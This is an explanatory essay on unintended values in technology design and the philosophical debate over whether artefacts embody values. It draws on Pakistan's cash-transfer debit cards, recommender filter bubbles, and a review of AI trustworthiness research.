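# Unintended values in technology design and the gap between designer intent and system behaviour

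## What it means for a technology to have values nobody intended

An unintended value is a good or a harm that a technology systematically promotes although none of its designers aimed at it. For example, a bank installs a cash machine with written instructions in a district where many people cannot read. The bank wants customers to be able to withdraw money at any hour without a clerk, and nobody there means to exclude anyone. Yet people who cannot read regularly leave without cash, or hand their card and PIN to someone who can read. Philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists study such effects because they are cases where a system does something its designers did not intend.

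Pakistan met this problem on a national scale when the Benazir Income Support Programme, which pays cash to women in the country's poorest households, changed how it delivered the money. It had first sent payments by post, but some mail carriers demanded a cut, so it began a national move to debit cards to ensure that families got their full payment (World Bank, 2012). The card came with written instructions. CGAP's *Literacy a Hidden Hurdle to Financial Inclusion* reports that none of the women researchers from the design firm Continuum talked to could understand any of the instructions. The consultancy Mott MacDonald made spot checks across the country between November 2013 and November 2016 and found the same difficulty among many women, especially in rural areas where literacy is low. According to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, 739 million adults and young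 people lacked basic literacy in 2024, and two-thirds of them were women.

Sociologists first raised the general question in Robert K. Merton's 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive action. Political theorists then applied it to devices. Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that artefacts have politics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* illustrates the claim with railways and nuclear energy, which seem to require a certain authoritative style of management. In computing, Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, was already urging people in the 1950s to take control of their new gadgets and stop worshipping them, as Friedman, Kahn and Borning recall in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*. In the 1990s computer ethicists applied the concern to particular programs. The best-known result is *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), in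 which Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined software for unfairness and traced where it came from. The field has since grown into digital ethics and AI ethics.

### The machine, its users and the rules

An information system, such as a network of cash machines or a hospital's patient records system, collects, stores and passes on information so that people can act on it. Most information systems are also sociotechnical systems, which means that they depend on devices, people and rules working together. In the Pakistani case, the devices were the card, the machine and the bank's network. The people included the recipient, her relatives and the shopkeepers who paid out money as agents. Under the rules, anyone with the card and the right PIN could collect the money.

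That rule mattered because the programme pays women to give them more say over money. *Using Biometrics to Deliver Cash Payments to Women* (Clark, Haseeb and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2016 only 20 per cent of the women in its sample collected the transfer themselves. In some households a male relative drew the cash and kept control of it. Illiteracy cannot explain the whole figure, because only about a third of the sample used cash machines at all, many women willingly sent someone else to save a journey, and only around half were free to go alone to nearby places such as a market or a clinic. The machine, custom and the rule together produced the outcome, so an engineer who inspected only the machine would have missed most of the explanation. Between 2017 and 2019 the programme replaced the card with a fingerprint check that required women to come in person, which more than tripled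 the probability that a woman collected her own money.

Design intent is what the designers aim to achieve with a system, including the good they hope it will serve. They build part of that intent into the object and put the rest into a use plan, which is their account of how to use the object to achieve its purpose. In *Developing Plans of Use*, Vermaas and Houkes (2003) give the example of a blow-dryer, which the user is meant to connect, switch on, move over the hair while rubbing it, switch off and put back. In their reconstruction, a rational designer believes that a user of the expected kind who follows the plan will reach the goal, and that belief depends on others about the user's skills and physical circumstances. The designer also has to communicate the plan through a manual, training or demonstration, because handing over a device and naming its function is generally not enough.

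Recipients of the Pakistani card had trouble at exactly these points. The use plan for a cash machine is short: insert the card, type the PIN, choose an amount, take the cash. Most recipients could read numerals, but Urdu runs from right to left, and Continuum's researchers frequently saw women type the PIN starting from its right-hand end. The screen showed only asterisks, so the women could not see the mistake. Spoken instructions did not help much, because phrases such as "top, right" confused people who had little practice turning words into hand movements. A series of photographs, one for each step, did work, and after seeing them the women were confident and eager to use the machine. The photographs changed how the use plan was explained but not the machine, which suggests that a good part of the barrier lay in the explanation. However, eagerness after a demonstration is weaker evidence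 than months of unaided withdrawals would be.

Designers can intend more than a technology's functions. Vermaas and Houkes imagine a designer who builds a sophisticated laser-guided saw partly to prove her skill and partly to win her company a share of the market. She intends both, but neither is a function of the saw, because neither is the goal of the plan for using it. Likewise, if a firm makes a subscription hard to cancel in order to keep the revenue, the obstacle is intended, even though the instructions for using the service won't mention it.

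### What people value and what is worth valuing

In this field, a value is something there is reason to regard as good, such as privacy, fairness or safety, and a disvalue is something there is reason to regard as bad, such as unfairness or danger.

Many designers use a looser definition. For Friedman and colleagues, a value is what a person or group considers important in life, and their examples range from friendship and clean air to morning tea. This definition is practical because researchers can find out what people consider important by asking them, but it works poorly for things nobody has thought about. People also sometimes value things that are bad for them and overlook things they have good reason to want.

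The women in the CGAP study could not pick out the amount on a cash machine receipt when other text or figures of the same size stood close to it. A woman who has never been able to read a receipt may not care about receipts, but she has reason to, because the receipt is her evidence that she got the full sum. An illegible receipt may not conflict with any of her values if values are only what people consider important, but it falls short, whether or not she complains, if values are what there is reason to regard as good.

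The stricter definition requires someone to say what the reasons are, and a designer who feels sure of them may override the people the system is for. Interviews and surveys are a necessary check on this, though they cannot settle what the reasons are. In design research, Friedman and colleagues also list values with ethical import separately from other preferences, and they warn that facts alone do not yield values. The stricter definition is still better for studying unintended values. A value that nobody intended is often one that nobody has noticed, and a definition based on what people already care about would miss it.

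### Unintended, unforeseen, unwanted, accidental

These four words, which people use almost interchangeably, concern different things: what designers aimed at, what they knew, who welcomes the result, and whether it happened by chance.

An effect is *unintended* if no designer aimed at it, either as a goal or as a means to one. A bank that chose difficult instructions to discourage poor customers would intend to exclude them, even if its final goal were only to lower costs. Ethicists have long used this distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes a principle under which it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. Philosophers dispute whether the distinction matters that much morally, but it is useful for describing designs either way.

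An effect is *unforeseen* if nobody expected it. Every unforeseen effect is also unintended, since nobody can aim at a result they haven't thought of. But people can foresee an effect without intending it, as the maker of a saw knows that it will spread sawdust but doesn't build it for that purpose. Foreseen side effects can be more serious. When Pakistan's programme changed to fingerprint checks, many women had to switch from cash machines to human agents. Officials knew of some of the risks beforehand and worked with the banks to provide enough payment points. Clark and colleagues found that illegal side payments to agents still rose, by 1.3 per cent of the expected payment. Describing such an effect only as "unintended" hides the fact that someone weighed a risk and accepted it.

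The designers only partly overlooked the literacy barrier. The instruction sheet had diagrams and icons for women who could not read, but the designers missed that people also have to learn what icons mean. A drawing of five fanned-out banknotes looked to the recipients like a badly drawn hand.

Some unforeseen outcomes could have been foreseen. As van de Poel (2023) points out in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, designers may not take enough care to look ahead, or they may lack knowledge that no reasonable effort would have given them. The outcome may also still be open, because it depends on choices other people have yet to make. These causes are hard to tell apart after the event. The trouble with the icons looks like a failure of care, because interviews and a few simple tests were enough to expose it, but Continuum's own researchers admit that they did not fully grasp the barriers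 when they began.

Whether an effect is unwanted depends on who is judging. Smartphone developers were not thinking of sign language when they set out to put video calls on phones, and Mind Matters (2024) describes deaf people as the unintended beneficiaries. The effect was welcome because American Sign Language relies on the face as well as the hands, and because for many deaf people a text message means writing in a second language, as Scientific American's *Sign of the Times* reports. Other effects divide opinion. A husband who used his wife's card to draw her payment presumably did not object to the rule that let him do it.

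*Accidental* effects happen by chance, and there is no particular reason to expect them again under the same conditions. The exclusion of people who cannot read is unintended but not accidental in this sense, because it will recur at every payment until somebody changes the machine or the instructions, or teaches the users to read.

### A single error and a standing tendency

Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguish bias from random error using the example of an automated credit adviser, a program that helps a lender decide who should get credit. If a random glitch alters one applicant's record and lowers the rating of someone who happens to have an ethnic surname, the result is unfair to that applicant. But they treat it as an error rather than bias, because the glitch could have struck anybody and would be no more likely to affect people with such surnames if it happened again. They call the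 program biased if it systematically gives poor ratings to people with ethnic surnames, because everyone in that group is then disadvantaged on grounds that have nothing to do with repaying a loan.

The glitch can be explained by what happened to one file at one moment, but that explanation doesn't help us predict who will be harmed next. The low ratings result from the rule, so anyone who knows the rule can predict who else will receive them. We can therefore learn little about a system's values from a single malfunction, but we may learn a good deal from a steady tendency.

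A regular tendency amounts to a value or disvalue only if there is something good or bad about it. For example, a credit adviser that regularly turns down people with consistently poor payment records treats one group worse than another, but Friedman and Nissenbaum do not count it as biased, because a lender has a relevant reason to avoid such applicants.

Real systems are often less clear-cut than these two examples. A fault might corrupt credit records at random, but more often when a name contains letters that the software handles badly. Each error would look like bad luck, but most would fall on one group. No single complaint would reveal this pattern. To find it, someone would have to compare how often records go wrong for applicants with the same payment history but different names. For the same reason, three years of spot checks by Mott MacDonald are stronger evidence than any one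 report of a failed withdrawal.

Even a steady and harmful tendency need not belong to the device. Literacy classes could enable people who cannot read to use a cash machine that now excludes them, without any change to the machine, which is some reason to place the disvalue in the sociotechnical system as a whole. But the same machine would exclude people in any other district where few can read, and that regularity depends partly on how its designers made it.

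## Intended, embodied and realized values

Deciding how much of the exclusion at a cash machine belongs to the machine itself requires a rule for separating an artefact's own values from those of the people around it. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed such a rule in *Can Technology Embody Values?* (2014). They distinguish between the intended value, which designers aim at; the embodied value, which belongs to the artefact; and the realized value, which comes about in use.

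Van de Poel and Kroes's immediate concern was value sensitive design, an approach in which designers deliberately build moral values into technology. The approach makes sense only if artefacts can hold moral values. Critics deny this, often with the slogan "guns don't kill people, people kill people". Van de Poel and Kroes therefore looked for clear cases of artefacts that do hold moral values.

### Why good intentions and good results are not enough

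The account relies on the idea that if a thing is valuable, people have reason to admire, use or look after it. But people can also have reason to treat a thing well when it isn't valuable. Suppose a man promises to give a friend a vase tomorrow. His promise gives him a reason to guard the vase against theft tonight, however ugly and useless it is. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reasons problem.

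Intended values run into the problem because the reasons lie in what the designers wanted. Engineers' sincere effort to make a safe car is a reason to think well of them, but the car may still be dangerous. Realized values run into it because the reasons may lie in misuse or freak conditions. A single fatal crash of a self-driving car, for example, may have had either cause. Likewise, a year without crashes doesn't show that a car is safe if its owner left it in the garage. In practice, nobody can observe realized values until the system is running, and by then it may have hurt people.

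### What it takes to embody a value

On van de Poel and Kroes's account, an artefact embodies a value when three things are true:

1. Its designers designed it for that value.
2. Its use is conducive to the value.
3. Its use is conducive to the value because they designed it for that value.

To design an artefact for a value, designers must at least try to give it the capacity to serve that value. They may also optimize it for the value or try to prevent uses that would destroy the value. "Conducive" means that the artefact can contribute to the value in appropriate circumstances, which in practice usually means when people follow the use plan.

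The word "because" excludes cases where a value is realized by luck. A medicine cabinet might have a childproof latch that any toddler can open, but a door that happens to stick so badly that no child can get in. The makers designed the cabinet for safety and it keeps children safe, but not because of their design, so it does not embody safety.

The account concerns values that matter for their own sake, such as safety, rather than usefulness. Van de Poel and Kroes doubt that usefulness is a value, because a knife that cuts well gives nobody a reason to cut anything. Something can matter for its own sake even if its value depends on its relations with other things. For example, a daughter may treasure her mother's wedding ring but not an identical ring in a shop. The value of artefacts also depends on such relations, because a heap of earth and stone is a dike only in relation to the people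 who gave it that function.

To explain how the setting matters, van de Poel and Kroes adapt a distinction from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. Some features generate a value, while others only enable or prevent this. The designed shape of a speed bump generates traffic safety. On a racing circuit, where the same bump is used to test drivers' skill, it no longer makes anyone safer. It still embodies safety there because it has the designed features that could generate it, but it realizes safety only on the road.

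In 2020, van de Poel extended the account to AI systems and applied the same test to rules and to whole sociotechnical systems. The Dutch rule of driving on the right embodies safety, because people made the rule for that purpose and following it keeps traffic safe. Whole systems are harder to judge, since hardly anybody designs one from scratch. Van de Poel therefore requires only that a system serve the value because of the components that people designed for that purpose. If officials in Pakistan introduced the fingerprint check to give women control of their money, the payment system as a whole could embody that value, even though the banks, the agents and the husbands had other aims.

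The 2020 version also differs from the original in that van de Poel treats the conditions as requirements, so an artefact that fails one of them does not embody the value. In 2014 the conditions were only sufficient, and a footnote left open whether an artefact could embody a value without meeting them. Sufficient conditions were enough for van de Poel and Kroes's argument, because a single clear case refutes the claim that artefacts can never embody values.

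### A dike, a knife, a pacemaker and a recommender

The sea dike is the easiest case. Engineers build it to keep the sea off the land behind it, and the safety of the people living there is hard to separate from that function, because the legal norms and design requirements for dikes concern safety. A dike that fulfils this function therefore embodies safety.

A murderer may find a bread knife quite conducive to killing, but the knife does not embody that disvalue. Its designers made it to cut bread, and killing is not part of its use plan. The knife does not embody the value of health either. Eating bread helps keep people alive, but ordinary knife makers do not design for health.

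Suppose the makers of a pacemaker design it for human well-being, but do it so badly that it is likely to kill the patient. The pacemaker meets the condition about design but fails the condition about use, so it does not embody well-being, even though the makers' intention may still be admirable.

Van de Poel's remaining example is a recommender system, a program that picks which videos, articles or products to show each person. Its designers want to serve their customers, but in the example it regularly helps to create filter bubbles, in which people seldom meet anything unfamiliar, and echo chambers, in which they mostly hear their own opinions repeated. How far real recommenders have these effects is an empirical question. Van de Poel associates the effects with two disvalues, untruth and a lack of respect. No designer aimed at either, so the recommender does not embody them under the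 2020 conditions.

Van de Poel grants that this conclusion might seem mistaken, and a comparison with the knife shows why. Both the knife and the program are excused because nobody designed them for the harm. But a murderer has to depart from the knife's use plan, whereas people end up in a filter bubble by opening the program, looking at what it offers and clicking, just as the designers expected. The harm recurs under proper use and comes from features the designers chose.

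Some philosophers avoid this problem by dropping the reference to intentions altogether. Van de Poel rejects this because people can misuse anything. If every possible misuse counted, artefacts would embody far too many values, and the bread knife would embody killing. This is a good argument against counting everything an artefact could do, but a weaker one for requiring designers to aim at the value, because the condition about use already excludes the murder if it refers to proper use. A definition that kept the use plan but dropped the designers' aim would not attribute killing to the knife, and would still attribute an unintended value to the recommender.

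Such a definition would have its own drawbacks. Cars pollute even when people drive them as their makers planned, and van de Poel and Kroes mention pollution as an unintended result of car design. Ordinary cars would then embody a disvalue. Many people would accept that, but the list of embodied values would grow long, and readers could no longer tell from it which values the designers had put in deliberately.

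### Where the gaps open and how to close them

The values a technology realizes can differ from those its designers intended in three ways, each of which calls for a different remedy. Designers may fail to build an intended value into the product. They may build it in, but people may use the product in ways that don't put it into practice. Use may also produce a value or disvalue that the designers didn't intend.

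| Gap | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended but not embodied | A pacemaker whose makers want to save lives but design it badly | Change the design |
| Embodied but not realized | A speed bump that ends up on a racing circuit | Change the use |
| Realized but never intended | A recommender that shuts its users into filter bubbles | Revise the intended values, then redesign |

Changing how people use a technology is often the cheapest remedy, because the technology itself stays the same. Step-by-step photographs, for example, helped Pakistani women use the cash machine. But this works only if the design is sound, so training will not help a patient whose pacemaker is badly designed.

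Revising the intended values means adding values that the original list left out. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) describes how engineers designed wind turbines primarily for sustainability, and studies then drew attention to their noise. A turbine can work exactly as planned and still disturb the neighbours, so quiet has to become one of the values engineers design for. Sustainability itself became a core value in energy technology only with the energy transition, so an old power station may fall short of a value that its designers were never asked to consider.

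Choosing a remedy requires knowing which gap exists, which can be difficult because an embodied value is a capacity and nobody can observe it directly. Investigators can compare what an artefact does in many different settings and infer what it contributes to all of them. They can also check what happens when people use it properly. Van de Poel and Kroes recommend this second method, but warn that proper use may bring about different values in different settings, and that designers may succeed only nominally, by prescribing an eccentric or unrealistic proper use.

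In the case of the cash machine, that prescription determines whether the customers or the bank must adapt. If proper use includes reading the instructions, as a bank could say, the machine embodies access to cash for everyone. The failure to realize that value is then a problem of use, which the bank could solve by teaching its customers to read. But if proper use means what poor rural women can realistically manage, the machine never embodied access for everyone, and the bank has to change it. Van de Poel and Kroes think that designers may sometimes ask users to change their habits and must sometimes adjust their own idea of proper use. They also expect designers to anticipate how people will use a product and to monitor what happens. But they give no rule for deciding when users should adapt, which is the main question in a dispute between a bank and its poorest customers.

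### Redesign and the duty to avoid a recurring harm

Van de Poel answers the recommender problem by arguing that design continues after a product goes on sale. He relies on Vermaas and Houkes's distinction between three ways of using an artefact. In passive use, people follow the designer's use plan. In idiosyncratic use, they depart from it for their own purposes and tell nobody. In innovative use, they work out a new use plan and pass it on to others.

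Suppose a deaf woman props her phone against a mug so that she can sign with both hands during a video call. If the phone's makers never thought of this, her use is idiosyncratic. If she then publishes instructions for other deaf people, the use becomes innovative. Van de Poel counts this as a form of redesign, even though the phone has not changed, because he treats an artefact as a physical object together with a use plan. Two identical phones with different use plans may therefore embody different values. Through redesign, an unintended benefit becomes intended, and the artefact comes to embody it.

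This works well for welcome surprises, which people have a motive to adopt, but not for filter bubbles, since nobody is likely to write a new use plan meant to mislead people. For such cases, van de Poel argues that when a system keeps producing a disvalue, its designers and users eventually acquire an obligation to redesign it. He cites Langdon Winner's remark that unintended consequences are usually "not not intended", which means that nobody aimed at them but nobody took care to exclude them either. At some point, not intending the harm is no longer enough, and the designers must aim at the opposite value. For the recommender, that would mean designing for truth and respect. Van de Poel therefore prefers to say that such a system fails to embody certain positive values, rather than that it embodies disvalues.

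The duty is plausible whatever one thinks about embodied values. A landlord who learns that tenants keep slipping on the stairs, for example, has to do something about it. However, van de Poel does not say how often a harm must recur, or how much the designers must know, before the duty begins. A company could therefore collect evidence for years and maintain that the duty had not yet begun.

Van de Poel's redescription of the recommender is less convincing. A recommender that spreads untruth does fail to embody truth, but so does a bread knife, and in the knife this is not a defect. To explain why the failure matters only for the recommender, we have to add that the recommender regularly promotes untruth, which van de Poel was reluctant to count as a disvalue of the artefact.

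Suppose also that a second company copies the program line by line without knowing about the filter bubbles. If it offers the copy to similar customers, they will probably end up in bubbles too. The second company has no bad intentions and no duty yet to redesign the program, but its copy has the same tendency to create bubbles as the original.

The wrong kind of reasons problem supports the same conclusion. Intentions and freak accidents were poor guides to an artefact's value because the reasons based on them lay outside the artefact. The reasons for objecting to the recommender, however, lie largely in how it selects material, and they would remain whatever its designers had wanted. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, therefore reaches a different conclusion about such harms, holding that a technology that perpetuates social inequality goes against fairness even if its creators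 meant well.

Van de Poel could reply that the disagreement is only about words, since both sides accept what the program does and what its designers ought to do about it. That may be enough for an engineer who already knows about the harm, but a school choosing between two recommenders wants to know what each will tend to do to its pupils before any harm recurs. Van de Poel's answer tells designers how to respond to an unintended disvalue, but it mostly restates the question of where that disvalue is without answering it.

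### What happened when researchers applied the scheme

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) later used the distinction between intended, embodied and realized values to review papers from AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics. They found 241 articles from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43 that contributed to understanding it. For each paper, they first noted the values it explicitly aimed at, then compared these with the values embodied in the systems and the outcomes in practice.

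Such judgements leave room for disagreement. Three researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers, and their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.91 after the team discussed the discrepancies and recoded papers. The higher figure shows that the researchers came to read the categories the same way, but not that an outsider would.

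Transparency was the most common intended value, appearing in 26 papers, followed by fairness in 19 and accountability in 12. Privacy appeared in eight papers, and security and human oversight in five each. Mehrotra and colleagues report a significant gap between these aims and what the systems embody or bring about. However, they illustrate the gap with individual papers and give no counts for embodied or realized values. In one paper, Ferrario and Loi warn that explaining an AI system's decisions may give people an unjustified belief that the system is trustworthy. In another, Kim, Watkins and colleagues consider how badly designed or manipulated signs of trustworthiness can mislead users.

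These examples concern what may go wrong, and the reviewed papers could hardly support a stronger finding. In 34 of the 43, the researchers did not explicitly check whether a system had the qualities in question, either by examining it or by studying it in real use. The review is therefore good evidence of what researchers in this field hope AI systems will do, but weak evidence of how often the systems fall short.

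The meaning of "embodied" has also shifted as people have applied the scheme. Mehrotra and colleagues write that the embodied value of a certification label depends on how well it fulfils its purpose of reflecting a system's compliance with the criteria. This comes close to asking whether the label works in practice. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), a guide to designing chatbots with the people who will use them, instead equates embodied values with those visible in prototypes and other intermediate products. Designers can inspect these early, but a prototype can display a good aim that the finished system does not serve, as could happen with the bad pacemaker. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) looks for evidence in the behaviour of AI systems, and uses simulations to test two methods of building moral values into them. Two teams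 could therefore report that a system embodies fairness, one after looking at a mock-up and the other after running the program.

Mehrotra and colleagues' main complaint is that researchers attribute the gap to "design flaws" or "unintended consequences" without asking what prevented people from carrying out their good intentions. The complaint is fair, although their own summary of the results lists much the same causes, along with societal biases. They want researchers to consider who has power over a system, including the few companies that develop most AI and the managers who decide whose concerns count. A company that earns money from clicks may know that its recommender narrows what people see, but have little reason to add truth to the values it designs for.

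## Whether an unintended value can belong to the artefact

When a recommender narrows what people see, critics may blame its users, the managers who set its targets or the program itself. Philosophers disagree about whether blaming the program makes sense. Some hold that artefacts have no values, so any fault must lie with people. Others, including van de Poel and Kroes, hold that an artefact has only the values its designers intended and successfully built in. A third group holds that an artefact can have a value nobody intended if it regularly promotes that value when people use it.

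### The argument that artefacts are neutral

The neutrality thesis is the claim that artefacts contain no values and only people do. Many people take it for granted. Heyndels quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who points out that GPS began as a way to launch nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas. Full arguments for the thesis are rare. The best known comes from the philosopher Joseph Pitt, in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies* (2014). Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs it as two premises and a conclusion:

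1. An artefact has values in a meaningful sense only if people can identify those values empirically from the artefact.
2. People cannot identify values empirically from artefacts.
3. Therefore artefacts either have no values or have them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second premise with the blueprint of an overpass. A critic looking for the value in the drawing can point only to a number, the height of the overpass above the road. The drawing contains many other numbers, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled reason to treat the height as a human value and the rest as measurements. Looking at the finished bridge doesn't help either, because there is nothing to find but bricks, stones and pavement.

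Pitt also asks whose values an artefact would contain. A football stadium means prestige to a university's president and a step towards a professional career to its players. An artefact may also work against the value it supposedly holds. If low bridges had prompted manufacturers to sell lower, cheaper buses, the bridges would have helped the passengers they supposedly kept out.

The word "trivial" in the conclusion refers to a sense in which Pitt accepts that technology involves values. Suppose engineers can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a cheaper one that they know less about. They have to decide how sure they must be that the cheaper method is safe, and this depends on how much they care about safety compared with cost. The ceiling will reflect their decision, but the result of any human decision reflects that decision in the same way, so Pitt concludes that we learn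 nothing special about technology from this.

He also worries, on moral grounds, that blaming the gun excuses the killer. Miller replies that neutrality can serve as an excuse too, since arms makers and dealers appeal to it to disclaim responsibility for what their weapons do. At the Nuremberg trials Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister, presented himself as someone who dealt only with technical matters and not with politics. These examples show that people can evade blame by either asserting or denying that technology is neutral, but they don't show whether it is neutral.

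### Where the argument fails

Miller argues against the first premise by distinguishing what exists from what people can detect. Values in technology often work well because few people notice them. High bars that divide a city bench into single seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and most passers-by never think about why the bars are there.

Heyndels finds this unconvincing, because Pitt requires only that somebody could identify the value. Most people could not tell from Twitter's code whether it boosts its owner's posts, but a competent programmer might. An investigator did find the value in each of Miller's own examples, so they cannot show that undetectable values exist. Heyndels seems right, and Pitt's demand is in any case reasonable in practice, since an inspector could do nothing with a value that no investigation would reveal.

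The second premise is much weaker. Miller answers the question about the stadium by comparing values with money. A five-dollar bill is still a five-dollar bill even if a few people refuse to believe it. An object's physical form also limits how people can interpret it. Nobody would see a dozen dingy benches beside a field as a symbol of a university's prestige.

Miller proposes a test to answer the question about the blueprint. An artefact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, needs certain physical features to perform that function effectively, and has no other reasonable justification for those features. The furnaces in Nazi death camps pass this test. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, which made the work faster, and they did not keep the ashes of different people apart, a design that only mass killing explains. On a blueprint, the depth of a roadbed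 usually has an engineering justification, but the height of an overpass may have none other than keeping certain vehicles out.

Miller acknowledges that this test does not cover most unintended values. In one well-known video, an HP camera follows a white woman's face but not a black man's. Early colour film reproduced light skin well and dark skin badly, and laboratories calibrated it with a photograph of a white woman. No part of the camera or the film existed to fail black people, so neither passes the test. Miller still thinks such failures can reveal the makers' tacit judgements about whose needs matter. That may often be true, but it traces the value to the makers' attitudes and leaves open what to conclude if they had no such attitudes.

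Heyndels has a more general answer to Pitt. If an artefact were only a physical object, people would find no values in it, but they would find no malfunctions either. A physical description of a broken hammer can be as complete as one of a working hammer, so people can call it broken only if they know what hammers are for. Engineers identify functions every day, and biologists can establish that the heart pumps blood even though nobody designed it. If people can discover functions empirically, they can also discover that a function is good or bad for somebody.

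Some of these functions are unintended. Heyndels gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a tribe's sense of identity. The members may keep the pole partly because it does this, although none of them has ever thought of it that way. On this basis, Heyndels holds that an artefact can go against a value even if its makers meant well.

A more modest version of neutrality survives these objections. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) takes it from Peterson and Spahn, who imagine a terrorist pressing a button on a suitcase. If the suitcase contains an atomic bomb, ten million people die, and if it is empty, nobody is hurt. The terrorist's intention is the same in both cases, but the device changes the consequences and therefore our judgement of the act. Peterson and Spahn accept that technology can make this kind of moral difference. The remaining dispute is whether such a difference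 can count as a value of the artefact, and whether it matters that somebody planned it.

### The case against requiring intent

Van de Poel and Kroes count a value as an artefact's own only if its designers aimed at it, which excludes values that arise from lucky accidents or misuse. In *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, Klenk (2020) objects that designers' aims are hard to know and that values that depend on them cannot change.

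Nobody can observe another person's intentions directly, so an investigator has to infer them. As Tollon explains the first charge, the artefact is a poor guide, because designers with different aims can arrive at the same design. Written records are better, but they can conflict. If one engineer designs a device and another then makes a physically identical one for a quite different purpose, an investigator who has both engineers' records of their purposes still needs a rule for deciding which intentions count.

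This objection is serious but not decisive. Courts routinely infer intentions from indirect evidence, and many design teams now write down the values they aim for. Van de Poel would also accept that two identical devices can embody different values if they have different use plans. Intentions are hardest to establish for old artefacts, large teams and designers with something to hide, and these are often the cases people argue about.

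The second charge is that artefacts could not gain new values over time if their values depended on what their designers originally wanted. Nobody can go back and change those intentions, so an artefact could only lose a value, by ceasing to serve it. Van de Poel's later idea of redesign answers part of this charge, since users who work out a new use plan and pass it on supply a new intention. It does not cover unplanned changes. For example, a cash machine in a district of confident readers may begin to exclude people when the population changes, even though nobody has redesigned it or adopted a new way of using it.

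Tollon adds that if intentions alone determine an artefact's values, those values seem to be in the designers' heads and not in the technology. This overstates the role of intentions in van de Poel and Kroes's account, because they also require the artefact to serve the value, and the deadly pacemaker does not.

### Consequences that recur across an artefact's main uses

In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, the philosopher Philip Brey (2009) argues that a consequence can belong to an artefact without appearing in every use. His account does not depend on the designers' aims. His opening example, a hammer, makes it plausible that artefacts are neutral, because people can use one to drive nails, flatten dough, hold down papers or kill someone, and it is hard to name any effect that all these uses share.

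Brey distinguishes between central and peripheral uses of an artefact. Central uses are accepted and frequent, and they account for the artefact's continued production. For a petrol car, they include driving to work, carrying passengers and goods, racing and fleeing crimes. Displaying the car in a museum, sheltering in it from the rain and using it as a barricade are peripheral, because cars would not be made for these uses alone. A consequence is built into an artefact if it normally follows from the central uses, as fuel consumption, pollution and noise do for a petrol car. When a built-in consequence promotes or harms a value, Brey calls it an embedded value or disvalue. For example, software that contains spyware leaks personal data in all its typical uses, so harm to privacy is one of its embedded disvalues.

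Brey means strong tendencies, not necessities. A car would still have a tendency to pollute even if its driver fitted a device to capture the exhaust gases. The strength of such tendencies depends partly on how fixed the setting is and how much the artefact does by itself. A hand tool does little until someone picks it up, while a bridge or a wall restricts people's movements simply by standing there.

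Brey uses an overpass 180 centimetres high to show the effect of a fixed setting. Wherever it stands, it blocks vehicles taller than that. If it crosses the main road from a city to an island, and the city's cars are lower than 180 centimetres but its buses are higher, it keeps buses off the island. If black residents also mainly travel by bus and most white residents own cars, it gives one racial group easy access to the island and denies it to another. Brey derives these effects from the overpass's height and facts about its surroundings, without referring to what the builder wanted.

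Brey accepts that the values embedded in a technology need not reflect its designers' values. A recommender system that regularly leads its users into filter bubbles could therefore embody a disvalue even if its designers meant well, and so could an exact copy made by a second company.

The account is less precise about how regular the effect must be. Brey refers in one place to consequences that recur in a wide range of uses, and in another to consequences in all the central uses. If half the people who use a recommender end up in a filter bubble, the program has a built-in disvalue on the looser wording but perhaps not on the stricter one. Researchers can measure how often the bubbles form, but someone still has to decide how often they must form for the disvalue to count as built in.

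### Actions that an artefact makes likelier

Klenk's alternative relies on affordances, a concept from the psychologist James Gibson. Affordances are the possibilities for action that an artefact offers to a particular kind of user in a particular setting. A desk, for example, affords writing to an adult and shelter to an animal. Klenk argues that artefacts make certain actions more likely in given circumstances, and that they embody values because people have reason to value what makes those actions more likely.

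An affordance therefore depends on both the artefact and its circumstances. Klenk denies that this makes affordances subjective, and compares them to colour. Even if "red" means looking red to normal observers in normal conditions, a tomato in a dark cupboard is still red. Similarly, a chair in an empty room still affords sitting.

This account avoids both of Klenk's objections to relying on intent. Investigators can find out what people tend to do with an artefact without reading its designers' minds, and the artefact's values can change when its users or surroundings change. The drawback is that an artefact does not necessarily keep its values in a new setting. Van de Poel and Kroes hold that the speed bump on a racing circuit still embodies safety, but on the affordance account it would seem to lose that value because it no longer makes safe driving more likely.

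The account also leaves a moral question open, because knowing what a technology makes people likely to do is not enough to judge its values. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025) focuses on how chatbots invite people to treat fluent, responsive text as if an agent had written it, even when they do not believe that the machine is conscious. Klenk says that whether this affordance is valuable depends on further questions.

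Tollon adds two distinctions. The first is between affordances that are merely available and those that are meaningful to a particular person. A forest path may be just a way out of the trees to one walker and the way home to another. A glass of water affords drinking to two people but attracts only the one who is thirsty. The second distinction is in force, or how strongly an artefact invites or demands an action. When British employers began to enrol workers in pension schemes by default, leaving them free to opt out, participation among eligible private-sector workers rose by more than a third. Workers could have joined under either arrangement, but the default made the invitation stronger.

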